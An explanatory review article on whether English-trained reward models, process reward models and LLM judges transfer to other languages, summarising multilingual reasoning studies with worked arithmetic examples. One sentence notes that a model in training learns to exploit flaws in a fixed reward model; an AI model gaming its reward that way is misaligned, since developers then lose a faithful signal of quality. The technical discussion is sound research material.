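# Do Reasoning-Quality Judgments and Reward Models Transfer Across Languages?

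## What reward models judge and what transfer would mean

A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score for its quality. Developers of large language models use these scores to choose between answers, discard bad ones, and train the language models further. Most of the data used to train reward models is in English, but people use the resulting language models in hundreds of languages. Cross-lingual transfer means that something learned from data in one language works in another. For a reward model, it would mean that scoring learned from English answers also works for answers in Korean or Swahili.

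The question is harder when a model reasons before it answers. Many language models write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace: the intermediate steps that come before the final answer. Take a small problem. Three trays hold 12 eggs each, 5 eggs break, and the rest sell at 2 coins apiece. How many coins do they bring in? A correct chain of thought has three steps:

1. 3 × 12 = 36 eggs
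2. 36 − 5 = 31 eggs left
3. 31 × 2 = 62 coins

A faulty solution has the error 36 − 5 = 29 in its second step, which leads to 29 × 2 = 58. A useful judge of reasoning has to tell this solution apart from a correct one and, ideally, find the line with the error.

### Scoring a whole answer

Reward models usually learn from pairs. For one prompt, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to score that one higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

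loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the score of a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss gets smaller as the better response's score rises relative to the other's. If the correct egg solution scores 2.0 and the faulty one 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores gives 1.70.

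This formula does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both egg solutions leaves the loss at 0.20. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, does not fix the level either, because it measures only how often a judge scores the better of two responses higher.

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. It learns from single solutions marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one at OpenAI on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The solutions were mostly marked by a program that checked the final answer. They point out that this method counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. For example, if the correct answer is 62, a solution that says 36 − 5 = 29 and then 29 × 2 = 62 would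 be marked correct.

Developers can also skip the special training and use a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran both kinds of evaluator on the same material. The judges received a written rubric and returned a grade from 1 to 5. The reward models received only the conversation and returned a number on a continuous scale. A judge's scale therefore has at least a verbal definition, while a reward model's scale comes only from its training.

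### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each reasoning step separately. It learns from step labels, marks saying whether one step is correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, give the usual per-step cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

The label yᵢ is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is not, and rᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. The loss is low when correct steps get high probabilities and wrong steps get low ones, and it rises most steeply for confident mistakes. In the faulty egg solution, the first two labels are 1 and 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.33, while scores of 0.9 and 0.9, which miss the error, give a loss of 2.41.

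The third step of that solution, 29 × 2 = 58, is hard to label because the arithmetic is right but 29 is the wrong number. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by supervising only up to the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same because correctness can become ambiguous after the first error. It also notes that some researchers use "process reward model" to mean a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. A step can be correct without improving that chance, such as a true but useless remark about the price of a dozen eggs.

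Comparing whole solutions requires combining their step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues average them. Suppose the steps of the faulty solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and each step of a correct three-step solution scores 0.9. The product is 0.16 for the faulty solution and 0.73 for the correct one, and the averages are 0.67 and 0.90. Both methods rank the correct solution higher, but averaging dilutes a single bad step, and more so in longer solutions.

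Step labels are expensive. For Lightman and colleagues, human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the answers. The advantage may depend on difficulty, though. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues (2022), which Lightman and colleagues set out to revisit, found the two forms of supervision about equal on grade-school problems.

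A cheaper way to label a step is to continue the solution from it many times and count how often the continuations reach the right answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, also describe pipelines that use formal proof tools or search a tree of continuations for the first error, and they warn that mistakes in automatic labels can propagate. As of August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central difficulty, and reports that automatically generated labels can be worse than the judgments of people or language models.

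### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. The result depends only on how the reward model ranks solutions to the same problem, and mostly on how it ranks the best-scoring ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. It adjusts the model so that its own responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, write the quantity to maximise as

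r(x, y) − β [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

averaged over prompts x and over responses y sampled from the model in training. π(y | x) is the probability that this model gives the response, π₀(y | x) the probability under the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With an outcome reward model the reward comes once, at the end of the response. With a process reward model it can come after every step, so that the faulty egg solution would lose reward at the subtraction and not only at the 58.

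To filter training data or block unsafe output, a developer picks a threshold and keeps every response that scores above it. A given score then has to mean the same thing across prompts, which neither the pairwise loss nor pairwise accuracy guarantees.

### Why the supervision is in English

Plain text is fairly easy to find in many languages, but judgments of quality are scarcer because in principle each one needs a person who reads the language and can assess the answer. Wu and colleagues add that developers should ideally collect new judgments from time to time, since a model in training learns to exploit the flaws of a fixed reward model. That work would have to be repeated for every language. OpenAssistant, a volunteer-built multilingual collection of human-rated conversations, had so little data in many of its languages that Wu and colleagues kept only English, Spanish and Russian.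 *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes work on reward models as skewed towards English. Step labels are scarcer still, and Wang and colleagues obtained theirs in other languages by machine-translating English datasets.

Wu and colleagues give a decent argument for expecting English supervision to carry over anyway. They reason that a good English response is normally still good after translation into Spanish, so a reward model built on a multilingual language model should score it highly in both languages. They allow that this argument is weaker where quality depends on culture. The egg problem loses almost nothing in translation, but advice on declining a wedding invitation might lose a lot.

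"Low-resource" describes a language with little text available for training, but the term has no agreed boundary. Zhou and colleagues use a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as a proxy for how much text in that language a model was trained on. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, count Hindi and Arabic as higher-resourced and Ukrainian and Korean as lower-resourced. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply the term to Swahili and Yoruba, which have much less text available than Korean. A finding about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the languages.

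### Four things that could transfer

Suppose a developer has a reward model built from English data and wants to use it on Swahili. At least four things might carry over: the ranking of two answers, the level of the score, the location of a wrong step, and the effect on a model trained with the scores. Some can carry over without the others. Here are invented scores for the two egg solutions in English and in an exact Swahili translation.

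| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution (62 coins) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Faulty solution (58 coins) | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Solutions above a cut-off of 1.5 | correct one only | both |

The ranking transfers perfectly, since pairwise accuracy is 100% and pairwise loss is 0.20 in both languages, and best-of-N would pick the right solution. The level of the scores does not transfer, because every Swahili score is 1.4 higher, and a filter set on English data lets the faulty Swahili solution through. Zhou and colleagues found that real evaluators also shift their scores between languages. Comparing several evaluators with one another will not necessarily reveal such a shift. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) proposes a correction for language-model judges that needs no human labels, but states explicitly that the correction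 does not remove a shift shared by all the judges. If every judge marked Swahili 5 points too low, only an outside reference, such as human ratings, would show the error.

A process reward model can rank solutions correctly in another language but misidentify the step that contains the error. Suppose it scores the steps of the faulty solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 in English, but 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in Swahili. The products are 0.16 and 0.22, both far below the correct solution's 0.73, so best-of-N works in either language. But in Swahili the model gives the correct multiplication a low score and the incorrect subtraction a high one. A student using the scores to find the mistake would check the wrong step, and reinforcement learning with step rewards would penalise it.

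A reward model that ranks responses well may still be poor for training, so its effect on a trained model must be tested separately. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model is likely to write. They measure the spread of these scores by their variance. If a model writes the correct and the faulty egg solution equally often, English scores of 2.0 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.5625. Swahili scores of 2.0 and 1.9 would rank the solutions just as well, but their variance would be 0.0025, or 225 times smaller. Razin and colleagues show that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of average variance, so other things equal, that minimum would be about six times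 longer with the Swahili scores.

Experiments on English tasks show the same difference between ranking and training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy on its benchmark with their performance in use. Across 113 reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. Accuracy was a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning, which the paper tested with 17 reward models. Models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similar results. Some high scorers did badly because they had been built from a different version of the language model than the one they were used to train, even when both versions came from the same Llama base model. High accuracy in Swahili would therefore be encouraging, but it would not show whether training on the reward model's scores would work.

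### Correct, supporting and faithful reasoning

"Good reasoning" also covers several properties. Reasoning is correct if each step is true and follows from what came before. It supports its answer if a reader who saw only the steps would arrive at the answer the model gave. Ovalle and colleagues test for support by deleting the final answer and asking an evaluator which answer the remaining steps lead to, with "inconclusive" as an option. Support and the correctness of the answer vary independently, as the eggs show:

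| Final answer | Steps support it | Steps do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| 62 (right) | 36, 31, 62 | 36, 29, 58 |
| 58 (wrong) | 36, 29, 58 | 36, 31, 62 |

Checking the final answer accepts every cell in the top row. A process reward model that works as intended should catch the subtraction in the top right cell. The bottom right cell is odder because all three steps are correct, but the model then gives a number that contradicts them.

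Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so faithfulness depends on the model as well as the text. A model that has seen the egg problem many times might already have the answer 62 before it starts writing, and its three correct steps would then be unfaithful because they played no part in reaching that answer. The faulty solution could still be faithful if the model did get 29 and work from there.

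Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) inserts mistakes into a chain of thought or paraphrases it. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) also cuts the chain short or replaces later steps with filler. Zhao and colleagues applied truncation and error insertion in languages other than English. In the egg example, an experimenter would replace 31 with 29 and let the model finish. An answer of 58 is evidence that the model was using the written steps. An answer of 62 is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the steps or may have noticed and corrected the subtraction error.

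A reward model that scores only the text gives the same score to two language models that write the same three lines, even if one calculates as it writes and the other had already fixed its answer. Step labels collected in English could therefore transfer to Swahili in all of the ways above, and produce Swahili reasoning that is correct line by line, without anyone knowing whether the language model depends on that reasoning.

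## Reasoning in languages other than English: where accuracy is lost

A reward model can only choose among the solutions that a language model writes, and in Swahili or Telugu those solutions are often much worse than in English. The language model may misread the question, reason badly, or give the right number in a form that the test does not accept. The cause of the failure matters for step labels because a checker trained on English solutions was trained mostly on the errors that models make in English.

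Much of the evidence comes from parallel data, meaning the same questions in every language. For MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math, 2022), Shi and colleagues took 250 word problems from GSM8K, an English collection, and had human translators put them into ten more languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Thai. The problems are like the egg problem, and guessing rarely works because the answers are numbers. MMMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI had professional translators translate the test questions of MMLU, an English benchmark, into 14 languages, including Yoruba. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

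### Making a model think in the user's language

Users can check a chain of thought only if they can read it, but reasoning models often think in English whatever the language of the question. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of changing this in eight open-weight models, six of them versions of Qwen and Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 series. For a German question, the first method added a German sentence to the prompt asking the model always to think in German. The second inserted a German sentence right after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, announcing that it would think in German, and the model continued from there. The researchers then used a language identifier to measure the share of sentences in each trace that were in the right language.

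When instructed to reason in Yoruba, no model wrote more than 20% of its reasoning in Yoruba. Starting the trace in Yoruba raised that share to between 73% and 97%, but average MMMLU accuracy across the eight models fell from about 31% to 22%. In Swahili, it fell from about 36% to 27%. Here are four of the models, with the share of reasoning in the requested language in brackets.

| | Yoruba, instructed | Yoruba, trace started | Swahili, instructed | Swahili, trace started |
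|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 26% (16%) | 8% (97%) | 21% (7%) | 4% (76%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% (7%) | 20% (91%) | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 28% (20%) | 25% (94%) | 38% (40%) | 35% (94%) |
| R1-Llama-70B | 40% (9%) | 36% (94%) | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |

Many of the Yoruba accuracies are close to chance, so small drops there mean little. Qwen3-14B clearly loses accuracy, by about half in both languages. R1-Llama-70B lost only one point in Swahili, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 62% in Bengali and from 65% to 75% in Hindi when it was forced to think in the user's language. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

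These models are also far behind the best ones now available. R1-Llama-70B averages a little under 70% across the MMMLU languages. On the forum Hacker News, be7a (2026) lists averages of 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and about 93% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *System Card*. The forum's *System Card* thread on the later Claude Mythos 5 gives a score of 93.2% on GMMLU, a similar test. Averages can hide a weak language, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still warns that output quality varies by language. Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* leaderboard gives the company's own system MMMLU scores of 91.9% in French, 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba. The difference between French and Yoruba is 8 points, compared with 36 for R1-Llama-70B under instruction. All of these scores measure final answers, so a model that answers Yoruba questions well may still be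 thinking in English.

### Exchanging traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the traces themselves were worse in some languages. They tested this by exchanging them, here with Chinese and Telugu as the pair:

1. The model solves the same MGSM problem in both languages, thinking in the language of the question.
2. The researchers keep the Chinese question but replace its trace with the Telugu one. They do the reverse for the Telugu question.
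3. The model has to give its final answer directly from the question and the borrowed trace.
4. The researchers compare accuracy before and after the exchange.

For R1-Qwen-14B the results were as follows.

| | Telugu trace | Chinese trace |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu question | 28% | 87% |
| Chinese question | 40% | 88% |

Changing the trace moves accuracy by 48 to 59 points, while changing the language of the question moves it by 1 to 12. The Chinese traces are clearly better, and the 87% shows that the model can find correct answers in them. But a finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model may be copying it without following the reasoning.

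The language of the question still has some effect. Given Telugu traces, the model did better with a Chinese question than with a Telugu one, perhaps because it understood the Chinese question well enough to correct some mistakes. Similarly, given Swahili traces, it scored 33% with English questions and 26% with Swahili ones.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers translated the forced traces into English with Google Translate before exchanging them. Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better after translation. Some of the loss therefore comes from the model's difficulty in using Swahili text, even text it wrote itself. Translation can also tidy up clumsy sentences, so the improvement isn't an exact measure of that difficulty.

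The exchange does not show whether a bad Telugu trace comes from poor reasoning in Telugu or from misunderstanding the question, but the instruction-only results offer a clue. In those results, R1-Qwen-14B wrote only 2% of its reasoning on Telugu questions in Telugu, yet it solved only 40% of those questions, compared with 87% of the Chinese ones. Most of the accuracy gap was present before the model was forced to reason in Telugu.

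### Misread questions

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) favour the explanation that models lose accuracy because they misunderstand the question. They divide the model's work into three stages, which are understanding the question, reasoning in English, and writing the response in the user's language. They define a language's gap as the difference between the model's accuracy in that language and its accuracy in its best language, and estimate how much of the gap each stage causes.

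To remove misunderstanding, they begin the trace with a sentence in which the model states the question in English, using the test's own English version. To remove errors in the written response, they read the answer from the trace instead. The two changes may interact, so each gets the average of two gains: the gain when applied alone and the gain when the other is already in place. For understanding, this is

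φ_U = ½ [ (S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T) ]

where S₀ is the original accuracy, S_U the accuracy with the English question, S_T the accuracy with answers read from the trace, and S_UT the accuracy with both. They attribute whatever remains of the gap to reasoning.

The largest effect was in Swahili. On the easy level of Polymath, a multilingual mathematics test, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% in Swahili and 96.5% in English. Giving the model the English question raised the Swahili score to 88.0%. Reading answers from the trace gave 31.7%, and both changes together gave 90.1%. The formula attributes about 59 points of the 67-point gap to understanding, 2 to the written response and 6 to reasoning. At Polymath's high level, which includes competition problems, the English question still raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the English score of 53.9%. The German gap on the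 easy level was only 8.5 points, and the formula attributes about 2 of them to understanding.

Kang and colleagues also measured how well five models translate each of ten languages into English. Translation quality correlated with reasoning performance at 0.951, which fits their explanation.

The method probably overstates somewhat how much of the lost accuracy comes from failures to understand the question. A model that has the English question can ignore the Swahili one, so any translation error in the test itself also counts as a failure to understand. The share attributed to reasoning is the remainder, which no experiment measured directly. More importantly, these models reason mainly in English, so the result explains why they fail on Swahili questions but doesn't show that they could reason in Swahili.

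Step supervision is difficult when a model misreads a problem, because its reasoning can still be valid for the misread version. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the model's output describes a Swahili question about oranges as confusing, ignores the condition that one orange is bad, and gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model likewise takes the Swahili for "5 eggs break" to mean that 5 eggs are added, and writes 36 + 5 = 41, then 41 × 2 = 82. The arithmetic is right and the second line follows from the first. Only a judge that understands the Swahili question can detect the error, and an English-trained reward model may misread the question in the same way. English step labels may not help much, because models rarely misread simple English questions, so such errors are probably uncommon in the data.

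Misreadings are hard to spot from the trace alone. Kang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini to judge from traces whether a model had understood the question. On the easy Polymath problems, its balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) was 71.7% for traces from Qwen3-4B and 51.9% for traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A small classifier trained on the reasoning model's internal activations reached 85.5% and 75.4%, respectively. They then used the classifier to decide which questions to translate into English. Translating 19% of them raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%, while translating all of them gave 89.4%.

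### What predicts the gap

MGSM has been public for years, so models may have seen its questions in training. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed questions with 100 templates whose names and numbers can change. Native speakers adapted the templates to 15 languages, using local currencies and units, and 20 versions of each gave 30,000 problems. Open-weight models scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the original questions. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian.

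They then fitted a regression to see which properties of models and languages predict a correct answer. Model size has the largest coefficient, at about 1.8 log-odds per standard deviation. The coefficient is 0.77 for the amount of text in the language, estimated from Common Crawl, and −0.25 for structural distance from English. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, one standard deviation more text in the language would raise that chance to 68%, and one standard deviation more distance from English would lower it to 44%. By this estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

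Larger models lose less accuracy in languages with little text, and so do models that reason before answering. Size had no detectable effect on the penalty for structural distance, and reasoning had a small effect that did not hold up in other versions of the regression. The language properties explain 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English where the regression predicted 75%. Developers therefore still have to test a given model in Marathi to know how well it does there, though using ten templates cuts the average prediction error from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

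Enevoldsen and colleagues also examined where errors appear in a solution, and their results complicate Kang and colleagues' account. Each template has a reference solution with marked calculations, such as 36 − 5 = 31. They checked whether a model's response contained the input numbers for each calculation, the intermediate results, and the final answer. The coefficient for amount of text was 0.32 for the input numbers, 0.45 for the intermediate results, and 0.77 for the final answer. The researchers conclude that the gap builds up throughout the solution and is not only a problem of parsing the question.

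That conclusion is reasonable, but finding the right numbers is only a small part of understanding a question. A model can copy the 5 correctly and still misread the question as saying the eggs were added. The error would then first appear in the intermediate result, as 41 instead of the reference's 31. Formatting also widens the gap at the final answer, because the test marks a response wrong unless it gives the answer in a particular notation. Models used the notation in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones.

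### Understanding Telugu and reasoning in Telugu

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) gave models questions in nine languages and made them reason either in English or in the language of the question, to separate reading a language from reasoning in it. One of the models was Qwen3-8B-Base, which they had trained on 20,000 English reasoning traces. Its results on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, show how far that training carried over to other languages.

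| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

The model solves 90.2% of the Telugu problems when it can reason in English, but its accuracy falls by 60 points when it has to reason in Telugu. The first result shows that it understands Telugu nearly as well as English, so poor comprehension can't be the main cause of the drop. The skills it learned from English traces carried over to Telugu questions, but mostly not to reasoning in Telugu.

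Larger models still lost accuracy on questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when they reasoned in the question's language instead of English. The loss averaged 28.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 series. In all nine languages, that model did no better than a 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English. Earlier studies with shorter chains of thought had attributed most of the gap to comprehension, and Barua and colleagues present evidence that the length of the chain explains the difference.

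The kinds of error also change. Barua and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify R1-Llama-70B's wrong AIME answers, and native speakers checked the classifications. Faulty reasoning steps made up 47.6% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 34.4% when it reasoned in the language of the question. Failures to produce usable text, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. A process reward model trained on English labels will have had few examples of these failures in its training data.

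Training on traces in the target language helped. Barua and colleagues machine-translated 1,000 English traces into each language and trained a separate Qwen3-8B-Base model on each set. Telugu accuracy on the AIME questions rose to 15.3%, compared with 3.3% after training on 20,000 English traces. French did slightly worse with the translated traces, which suggests that English supervision was already transferring well to French. On average, translated traces also worked better than traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote directly in the target language, though Marathi was an exception. This is decent evidence that English reasoning can be useful training data once translated, but labels on individual steps may behave differently from whole traces.

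### What accuracy misses in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek on a much larger scale. They work at Sophea AI, which released the models. Although they call Greek low-resource, it has far more text online than Telugu or Yoruba. Their training data contained about 118,000 examples, half of them with reasoning. Most of the reasoning traces came from commercial models that wrote new solutions in Greek to translated problems. The researchers kept a trace only if its final answer was right, so traces with faulty reasoning could still pass.

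Before training, none of 1,000 traces on Greek questions was in Greek. Afterwards, the four released models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of questions. Accuracy is harder to interpret because it varies with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point spread is larger than any effect they measured from changing the data or the training method. The share of Greek reasoning did not change across the three runs. At this scale, a single comparison of accuracy before and after training is therefore weak evidence of training's effect. The same caution applies to small differences in the other experiments here that rest on one training run.

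In a test that used the same questions and answer language, and varied only the language of the reasoning trace, accuracy in Greek and English differed by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An earlier comparison had shown a 17.5-point loss for reasoning in Greek, but its English questions were easier. The large losses that Barua and colleagues found in Telugu may therefore be avoidable with enough training in the language. However, the Greek tests were easier than the AIME, and nobody has shown the same result for a language with as little text as Yoruba.

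The released models still score lower in Greek than the models they started from, partly because they don't always follow the requested answer format. The Qwen version fell from 92.9% to 83.3% on mathematics, and 18% of its responses lacked the requested answer line. Among responses that included the line, the scores were 96.0% before training and 95.8% after. Those responses may have been to easier questions, so this comparison could understate the loss. On commonsense questions, a gap of 4 points remained even among correctly formatted responses.

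Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tried selecting training traces by a structural score that was higher for traces with signs of backtracking and checking. Training on the 15,607 highest-scoring traces gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the same number chosen at random.

Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify. According to Kang and colleagues, Park and colleagues had earlier found that rewarding accuracy can push a model back towards reasoning in English. That did not happen here, as 98.2% of the traces were still in Greek. The share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24% to 2.5%.

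## Ranking answers: English reward models tested in other languages

When a language model writes several Korean answers to a question, a reward model can pick the best one. Hong and colleagues tested whether it is better to train that reward model on English preferences or on the same preferences translated into Korean. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five public datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had labeled more than half of the pairs. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each version of the data, starting from two multilingual language models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

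They tested the results on RewardBench, which they also translated into the four languages. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%. The reasoning items are mathematics and programming problems, so a typical item resembles a choice between the correct egg solution and the faulty one.

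The table gives the English-trained reward model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the reward model trained on the test language, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

| Test language | All categories | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3, +2.6 | +6.9, +5.4 | +7.2, +2.0 |
| Italian | +6.0, +3.2 | +9.4, +3.2 | +7.6, +6.1 |
| Korean | +4.3, +4.3 | +12.9, +12.2 | +0.2, +2.3 |
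| Chinese | +4.6, +2.8 | +26.7, +16.9 | −14.0, −11.1 |

English-trained reward models score higher overall in every comparison, but in Chinese their lead comes entirely from the reasoning items. The overall score weights the four categories equally, and without reasoning, the English-trained models would trail the Chinese-trained ones in Chinese by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. A developer of a Chinese chat assistant would do better with the Chinese-trained reward model.

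The 26.7-point gain is also due in large part to a very weak comparison model. On Chinese reasoning items, the English-trained Llama model scored 79.3%, while the Chinese-trained one scored 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.

One plausible reason that reasoning items transfer well is that equations and program code look much the same in a Chinese solution as in an English one. Another is that reward models may be relying on formatting. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench's preferred mathematics solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model that scores boxed answers higher could choose correctly without checking any arithmetic, and the boxes would probably survive translation. Hong and colleagues don't report mathematics and programming separately, so it is hard to know how much this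 matters.

They also used the reward models to train a language model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers then trained Qwen on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Training with the English reward model raised Qwen's win rate by up to 9.3 points, in Spanish. The English reward model did better than the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and about equally well in Chinese. No people judged the answers, so these results depend on GPT-4o judging well in all four languages.

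### Does English training preserve more of the base model?

A multilingual language model already has useful internal representations (the patterns of activation that a text produces inside it) of many languages. Hong and colleagues argue that English has the advantage because training in English changes these representations least, so more of the model's knowledge of Korean or Chinese remains available to the reward model.

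To measure the disturbance, they ran the same passage in five languages through each reward model and took the final activations for each version. This gives five vectors, which they stacked into a matrix. The matrix has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which describe how far the vectors spread out in different directions. Their measure is the share of the largest one:

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

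f is 1 if all five vectors point the same way, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model on this measure. Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it, towards treating all five languages alike. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama also lost more accuracy when trained on translated data.

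The second half of the argument is that the original representations are worth keeping. In Llama and Qwen, the vectors for words and word fragments have similar lengths in all five languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which learned mostly from English text, the English vectors differ in length from the others. Hong and colleagues take the similarity in Llama and Qwen as a sign that those models learned each language properly.

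This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is a correlation across ten reward models. Clumsy translations in the training data could cause both the larger changes to the representations and the lower accuracy. Bringing languages closer together also may not do harm, since a reward model that represented the Korean and English egg solutions identically would transfer perfectly between them. A more direct test would penalise changes to the representations during Korean training and check whether accuracy recovers.

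### Original English against machine translation

The bigger problem is that the English reward models were trained on original text and all the others on machine translations. Machine translation can drop a condition from a question, garble a line of code, or correct the mistake that made one answer worse. If it changed "36 − 5 = 29" to "36 − 5 = 31", for example, the pair of answers would teach the reward model nothing about arithmetic. The comparison therefore can't separate any advantage of English from the effects of translation errors.

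In their appendix, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, and most of the English advantage disappeared. This result gives some reason to suspect translation.

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.1% | 81.0% | Spanish, 81.0% |
| Italian | 80.0% | 79.1% | Spanish, 80.7% |
| Korean | 73.3% | 72.7% | English, 73.3% |
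| Chinese | 70.7% | 69.6% | Spanish, 73.2% |

Differences of about a point could easily come from chance in training. But the model trained on text translated into Spanish is best or joint best in three of the four languages, so training on English is clearly not essential. In Chinese, the Spanish-, Italian- and Korean-trained models all beat the English-trained one. The change may be because a larger model is less affected by noisy translations.

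The Chinese-trained Llama model also produced an odd result. It scored 86.6% on the original English reasoning items but 52.6% on the Chinese versions of the same items. It could evidently still judge reasoning in English but not in Chinese, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the gap. Bad test translations can't fully explain it either, since the English-trained model scored 79.3% on the same Chinese items. My best guess is that the Chinese-trained model learned quirks of machine-translated Chinese that misled it, but no experiment has tested this.

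A fair test needs preference data that people wrote and judged in Chinese as well as data that people wrote and judged in English. Researchers would translate each set into the other language and train four reward models of the same size:

| Data originally in | Trained on English text | Trained on Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| English | original | translated |
| Chinese | translated | original |

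Hong and colleagues report results only for the top row. If English is the better training language, the models in the English column should do better in both rows. If translating the training data makes the model worse, the model trained on original text should do better in each row.

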